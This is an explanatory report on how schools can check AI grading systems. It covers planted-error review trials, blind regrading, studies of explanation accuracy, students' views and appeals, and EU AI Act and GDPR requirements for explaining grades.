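Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI correctly, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings. They argue that the ratings can't replace the behavioural measures, because a person can trust a system highly without judging its individual answers well. Asking teachers whether they trust or like a display is quicker than measuring their behaviour, and satisfaction is still worth recording because teachers may refuse to use a display they dislike.

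Reviewers' agreement with the grader can rise because the grader improves or because reviewers stop checking, so it is no better as an outcome measure. Acceptance rates in daily use have the same problem.

Counting only the errors caught would be misleading too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to detect every error (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). The trial therefore also has to count the correct grades that reviewers change.

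### An example with 400 grades

Suppose the school's trial gives these results:

| | Scores alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades caught | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Sound grades wrongly changed | 18 of 360 (5%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 12 |
| Reviewing time | 10 hours | 25 hours |
| Errors caught per hour | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Wrong grades after review | 46 | 34 |

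The likelihood ratio divides how often reviewers change wrong grades by how often they change correct ones. It is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 when reviewers see only scores and 60 ÷ 5 = 12 when they also see explanations. Both groups changed the same number of correct grades, so the explanations did more than make reviewers more willing to change grades.

Teachers who saw only scores caught the most errors per hour, but that measure doesn't count the correct grades they changed to wrong ones. They fixed 12 grades and introduced 18 new errors, so the school would have had fewer wrong grades without their review.

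The catch rate rose by 30 percentage points, but there were only 40 wrong grades per display. A rough 95% interval for the gain is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40)

or about 9 to 51 points. This treats every judgement as independent, although a careful teacher will tend to catch several errors and a hurried one few. With five errors per teacher and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one teacher's judgements, the interval widens to about 5 to 55 points. Halving its width would take four times as many grades and teachers, or about 140 hours of reviewing instead of 35.

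With explanations, teachers caught 12 more errors but spent 15 more hours, or 75 minutes per additional error. The school has to decide whether catching a wrong grade is worth that much of a teacher's time. It also has to decide what happens to the grades teachers change. If a second teacher checks each change (30 with scores alone, 42 with explanations), she can reverse the 18 mistaken ones. The table shows the best choice, not counting the second teacher's time.

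| Cost of a wrong grade, in teacher time | If a second teacher checks changes | If changes stand |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 minutes | No review | No review |
| 50 to 75 minutes | Scores alone | No review |
| 75 minutes to 4 hours 10 minutes | Explanations | No review |
| Over 4 hours 10 minutes | Explanations | Explanations |

A wrong mark on a weekly quiz probably belongs in the first row, and a wrong mark that loses a student a university place probably belongs in the last. The boundaries between rows are as uncertain as the trial's estimate of the gain. Each extra error caught takes about four hours if the true gain is 9 points, and about 45 minutes if it is 51 points.

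### Regrading a sample blind

The school could use the same 25 hours for blind regrading, in which teachers mark a random sample of answers without seeing the automated grades. Ofqual notes that team leaders who review an examiner's marks are more likely to agree with them, which gives exam boards a good reason to hide the first mark.

If an answer takes six minutes to mark, teachers can regrade 250 of the 400 answers in 25 hours. About 25 of those have wrong grades, and teachers who detect 80% of them would find 20, compared with 24 for reviewers using the explanations. At under five minutes per answer, regrading would find more than 24, though someone would still have to settle the disagreements. The 80% may be optimistic for essays. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that Ofqual found a small overall benefit from having a second examiner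 mark each paper, but not in every case.

Regrading also lets the school estimate the grader's real error rate, which a planted-error trial can't do. If 25 of the 250 grades are wrong, that rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Comparing average marks would also show whether the grader is consistently generous. But about 15 students outside the sample would keep wrong grades unless the school uses the results to fix the grader and mark their answers again.

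### Judging the grader by its results alone

No More Marking, a British company, sells a service in which AI judges compare two pieces of writing and choose the better one. A statistical model turns many such choices into scores. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Wheadon, its chief executive, argue that schools should evaluate the AI judges by their reliability and validity. The article ends with an offer of free credits.

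Reliability means getting the same result again, and they report that their AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do. They accept that this isn't enough, because an AI that measured only essay length would be very reliable. For validity, they report that AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of comparisons, while two humans agree on about 85%. The AI scores also rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on writing would predict.

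This is reasonable evidence for comparing schools or following a year group, whether or not the AI can explain its judgments. It is much weaker evidence about one child's score. Averaging many comparisons removes random mistakes, but if the software misreads a child's handwriting, every AI judge may compare the same faulty text. A teacher commenting on No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale* reports transcription problems and suspects that they mainly affect infant writers. Her school now plans to use AI for at most half of the judging for young children.

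The company recommends that humans make 10% of the judgements, so that people see every piece of writing twice. Christodoulou also reads the essays that humans and AI disagree about most. She says most of these disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, so a check on the AI can also reveal human mistakes.

### Whether the explanations are true

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) measured the accuracy of explanations and marks separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, graded 60 students' handwritten exams, in Arabic and English, for a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the exams without seeing Claude Code's grades and later judged whether each of its explanations was correct.

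The totals had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. But the expected range for a single paper ran from 0.66 marks below AlGhamdi's total to 2.01 above it, which is enough to change some students' grades. Of the explanations for lost marks, 92.8% were accurate, but accuracy varied greatly by question type.

| Type of question | Agreement on marks (kappa) | Accurate explanations of lost marks |
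|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.98 | 33 of 36 |
| Short written answer | 0.73 | 54 of 58 |
| Drawing | 0.74 | 3 of 11 |
| Analysis | 0.67 | 67 of 68 |
| Evaluation | 0.65 | 48 of 48 |

Marks for drawings agreed about as well as marks for written answers, yet most of the explanations for drawings were wrong, which a school that compared only scores would have missed. A grader can also describe a student's mistake correctly and still deduct the wrong amount. On the evaluation question, every explanation of a lost mark was accurate, but the grader and AlGhamdi gave exactly the same mark only 59% of the time.

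*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) found a similar gap in 3,851 answers. More than 90% of the AI's scores were within one point of an independent reviewer's, but reviewers judged 10.67% of its evaluations incorrect. In some cases, the AI was too lenient with students whose explanations followed familiar steps but contained false reasoning.

AlGhamdi then rechecked the 116 marks, out of 440, on which the two graders differed by at least half a mark. As a result, 11 human marks and seven AI marks changed. A school that treated every human mark as correct would have counted those 11 disagreements as AI errors.

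The method has weaknesses, though. AlGhamdi wrote the exam, marked it, coded the explanations and settled the disagreements while able to see both marks. Nobody rechecked the marks the two graders agreed on, though some of those may also have been wrong. The published agreement figures also use the corrected marks. On 15 other papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the average difference was 1.45 marks instead of 0.85. The samples are small, but the corrections could explain much of that gap. A school should calculate agreement from the original marks and report the corrections separately.

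### Checking a display in daily use

A display that worked in a trial can stop helping reviewers catch wrong grades once they get used to it. The clearest warning is that reviewers start leaving planted errors unchanged. If a teacher usually catches 60% of them, she would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time by chance. Other warnings are review times too short for reading the answer and rationales that nobody opens any more.

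*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers change a system's decisions with how often the system is wrong. If blind regrading shows that 10% of grades are wrong and reviewers change 1%, at least nine-tenths of the errors get through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in AI agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A team that uses one model to screen another's grades could do the same with planted grading errors.

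Reviewers may also lose the marking skill they need to use the display well. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could explain the drop, but the finding is a good reason to have teachers mark some answers unaided.

Exam boards in England already test examiners during live marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes "seeds", answers whose marks senior examiners have already agreed, which the boards mix in at random. An examiner whose mark is very different may have to stop and retrain. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) puts the usual share of seeds at about 5%. The student gets the agreed mark, whatever mark the examiner gives.

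Planted errors need the same protection even more urgently, because the school knows the grade it shows the reviewer is wrong. The school should plant them in answers whose grades it has already settled, and the software should send out the settled grade whatever the reviewer does. The software should also keep the reviewer's decisions on planted errors out of any data that trains the grader.

*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their review is meaningful. The school should tell teachers in advance that some grades are deliberately wrong and how it will use the results, but not which grades are wrong. If each teacher reviews ten planted errors, one who catches four and one who catches six may be equally good at spotting them, so the results are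 better evidence about the explanation display than about either teacher.

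## Explaining a grade to the person who received it

A teacher with 200 essays may have 1,200 verdicts to review, and a minute or two of explanation is too much to read 200 times. It is no burden for a student who has only one grade to read and spent an hour on the essay. Students also know their own work, so they notice at once if the grader missed their second page, and they have a motive to object if the mark is too low.

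Knowing the work has a drawback, though. The student who wrote "goes off as gas" remembers meaning carbon dioxide and may not see that the words leave it open. He probably hasn't seen the marking scheme either. An explanation for him could read:

"Carbon dioxide: 0 out of 1. You wrote that the sugar 'goes off as gas'. This point requires the name of the gas, so 'carbon dioxide' would have earned the mark. The plant gets lighter because it loses this carbon. An AI system proposed the mark and your teacher confirmed it."

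The message to the student has to explain the final mark. If the teacher changed a verdict, or kept it for a different reason, the automated grader's rationale is out of date and the student shouldn't receive it. The software can build the message from the final verdicts and ask the teacher for a short reason wherever her verdict or reason differs from the grader's.

### Students seldom appeal against marks they did not earn

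Some students will find grading errors that their teachers miss. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an article on the education news site EdSurge, Swanson (2026) describes a grader he built for his engineering classes. A few times it deducted points for things students had done, usually because the screenshot was missing part of the page or the writing was hard to read. The students complained, and he restored the points after checking their work. He finds that students are much more willing to tell him the AI made a mistake than to tell him he did. This is one teacher's impression of his own students and tool, but it makes sense because students can blame the software without accusing the teacher.

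All the mistakes Swanson describes had lowered students' marks. A student whose mark is too high has no reason to complain, and may not know it is too high. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Li, Hsu and colleagues deliberately made an automated grader give wrong verdicts. Students were less likely to notice when the grader marked a wrong answer right, and these errors harmed their learning. When it marked a right answer wrong, only some students learned less.

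In an invented example, a grader gets 40 of 400 grades wrong, with 20 one mark too low and 20 one mark too high. The school decides every appeal correctly.

| Grade | Students | Appeals | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark too low | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One mark too high | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct | 360 | 20 | None to correct | 0 |

Appeals remove a quarter of the errors but make the grades slightly too generous on average. The developer sees ten successful appeals, all about marks that were too low, and could easily conclude that the grader is too strict. Making it more lenient would add to the 20 errors that nobody reported. The school therefore still needs teachers to regrade a random sample, including answers with full marks.

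### What students think of AI graders

In two studies from early 2026, students gave their opinions of AI grading. Neither study compared those opinions with the accuracy of the students' own grades.

Orgill and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 155 students on an introductory computing course at a large American university. The students explained in plain English what pieces of code did, and GPT-4 marked their explanations and suggested improvements. One group of 81 students first read a statement that the grader was about as accurate as a human, judged overall meaning rather than keywords, and was occasionally wrong, and they answered quiz questions about it. Beside each exercise, they also saw the grader's accuracy in earlier tests and how many student answers those tests had used. The other 74 were told only that an AI would grade them.

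Afterwards, both groups rated their agreement with nine statements from −2 to 2. The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Told about the grader | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I am satisfied overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

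Both groups had the same grader, so the information seems to have made students think the grader was more accurate without making it so. Some students may have repeated what they had just read. The result could also be a coincidence. Even if the information had no effect on any of the nine ratings, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one difference looking this strong.

The information made little difference to how often students complained that the grader was too strict. Among those who commented, 14 of the 53 students who had received the information made this complaint, as did 13 of the 44 who had not. The information also didn't make students more eager to have the grader mark their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students accepted AI grading because they could already appeal to course staff.

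The statement also advised students to reword an answer if the grader rejected it, since the grader might be wrong. It had no matching advice about answers the grader accepted. A school could add that a tick doesn't prove an answer is right, which might help students catch the errors they rarely notice.

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, surveyed 27 undergraduates about their final programming projects. Teaching assistants had already graded the projects and given feedback. The researchers had ChatGPT grade the same projects with the same rubric, and the students compared the two versions, knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they gave the AI's grading an average of 4.2 for fairness and 4.12 for clarity and transparency. When comparing the two directly, 60% thought the assistants' feedback was fairer, although the AI had given higher grades, and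 55% trusted the assistants more, but 57% found the AI's feedback clearer. With 27 students, none of these majorities is clearly different from an even split.

The comments are more useful for a designer. One student found the AI fairer because it pointed to specific examples in the code when it deducted points. A group that scored 29 out of 68 said the AI had marked features as missing that were in their project. A third comment praised the assistants for knowing about requirements that weren't in the rubric, which might seem less fair to a student who had followed the rubric.

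The study has no independent mark for any project, so it can't show whether the AI or the assistants graded more accurately. A student who thinks a grade is unfair gives the school a good reason to check it. But grades that a whole class thinks are fair may still be wrong, especially if they are too high.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include some automated graders. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a grader is high-risk only if its assessment affects a student's final results. A grader for a weekly quiz is high-risk if the quiz counts towards the final grade, but a tutoring program that only gives feedback is not.

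The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems still apply when a teacher confirms each grade. The high-risk examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Education and vocational training* include systems that only propose grades for work that counts. The list exempts a tool that looks for inconsistencies in grades teachers have already given, if a person investigates whatever it flags.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. A display that leads teachers to accept wrong grades would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

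*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives students a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the student and the student considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed final exam might qualify, but one lost mark on homework almost certainly would not.

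Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them and, for decisions of this kind, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

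*XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, 2026) says that a grade will generally fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if an educator formally confirms it. That may not hold in a school where teachers confirm nearly every grade the AI proposes. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A court might treat an AI's proposed grade the same way.

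| Rule | Does it cover grades that a teacher confirms? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Yes, if the grade counts | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Yes, if the decision is based on the AI's output and has a significant effect | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15: information about the logic | Usually not, unless the confirmation is a formality | Since May 2018 |
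| GDPR, Article 22: limits on automated decisions | Usually not, unless the confirmation is a formality | Since May 2018 |

The AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The Omnibus postponed Article 14 and the rule that classifies graders as high-risk, but not Article 86. Students' right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems therefore seems to take effect before the rule that classifies graders as high-risk.

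The Act will also cover high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If Estonia put a grader into service in 2027 along with its new computer-based exams, it might have until 2030 to comply. A student who asks for an Article 86 explanation today would probably struggle to enforce the request.

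### Whether a full reasoning trace would be enough

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that Article 15 entitles such a person to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that an organisation could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

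A model's full reasoning trace would probably fail this test. It usually isn't concise, and it may not describe the principles actually applied, because it can leave out what affected the score.

The short message about carbon dioxide comes much closer, because it shows the student what change would have earned the mark. If the automated grader decided alone, the school should run it on the reworded answer to check that the change earns the mark. If a teacher decided, she can say whether she would have accepted the new wording.

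Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck warn that such explanations can encourage superficial improvements. The student might learn to write "carbon dioxide" without understanding why it matters, which is a good reason to keep the sentence about the plant getting lighter.

The ruling concerns automated decisions under the GDPR, so it may not apply to a grade that a teacher has actually reviewed. Its standard is still sensible for any explanation given to a student. Article 86 doesn't specify a form or level of detail. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

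A school should keep the trace even if it never sends it to the student. In the same case, the Court said that a company claiming that information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A school that buys a grader should therefore have a contract that gives it access to these records.

### A record for appeals

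A student can use the short message to decide whether to appeal. Whoever hears the appeal needs to know what the grader received, what it proposed and what the teacher did with the proposal. The record below is for the version of the plant example where the marking guidelines accept "gas" if the answer mentions respiration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Student's work | Scan of the answer, with the text the grader read from it |
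| Rubric version | Version 3, including guideline notes 6 and 7 |
| Grader | Model, prompt version and date |
| Verdicts | Photosynthesis, respiration and sugar met; carbon dioxide not met |
| Quotation for the disputed point | "goes off as gas" |
| First review | Class teacher confirmed 3 out of 4 and changed nothing |
| Appeal | Second teacher awarded the carbon dioxide mark because note 7 accepts "gas" here |
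| Final decision | 4 out of 4, second teacher |

The scan matters because a grader can misread a page or receive only part of it, as in Swanson's class. The person who hears the appeal should compare the scan with the original work. The rubric version matters because a teacher may have added an accepted answer after the grader marked this script. Without the rubric version, nobody could tell whether the grader failed to apply note 7 or never received it.

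The record should keep the grader's verdicts separate from the teacher's changes. If the software overwrites "not met" with "met", the school loses the evidence that the grader made a mistake. For an Article 86 explanation, the school could use the grader's proposal and the teacher's changes to describe the AI's role, and the final verdicts and quotations to explain the main elements of the decision.

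The entry for who decided the grade has to be accurate. Swanson's tool could once return grades and comments to students before he had seen them, and one student thanked him for an encouraging comment he had neither written nor read. He removed the feature in April 2026 and now reviews every grade first. He recommends telling students plainly that AI drafts the grades and comments and the teacher reviews them. If a teacher confirmed 30 grades with one click, the record should show that, because an appeal may be the first time a person reads the student's answer carefully.

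Swanson and one of his school's administrators agreed that when a student contests a grade, the teacher should regrade the work by hand. A second teacher who marks the disputed point before opening the record would be a better check, because she has no earlier decision of her own to defend and hasn't yet seen the automated grader's decision.

The record can also help students who didn't appeal. Once the second teacher has accepted "gas" under note 7, the school can search the other records for answers that lost the carbon dioxide mark for using the same word, and regrade them. Otherwise, only the student who appealed gets the mark. The school should also search for marks the grader awarded against the guidelines, since no student is likely to report those.
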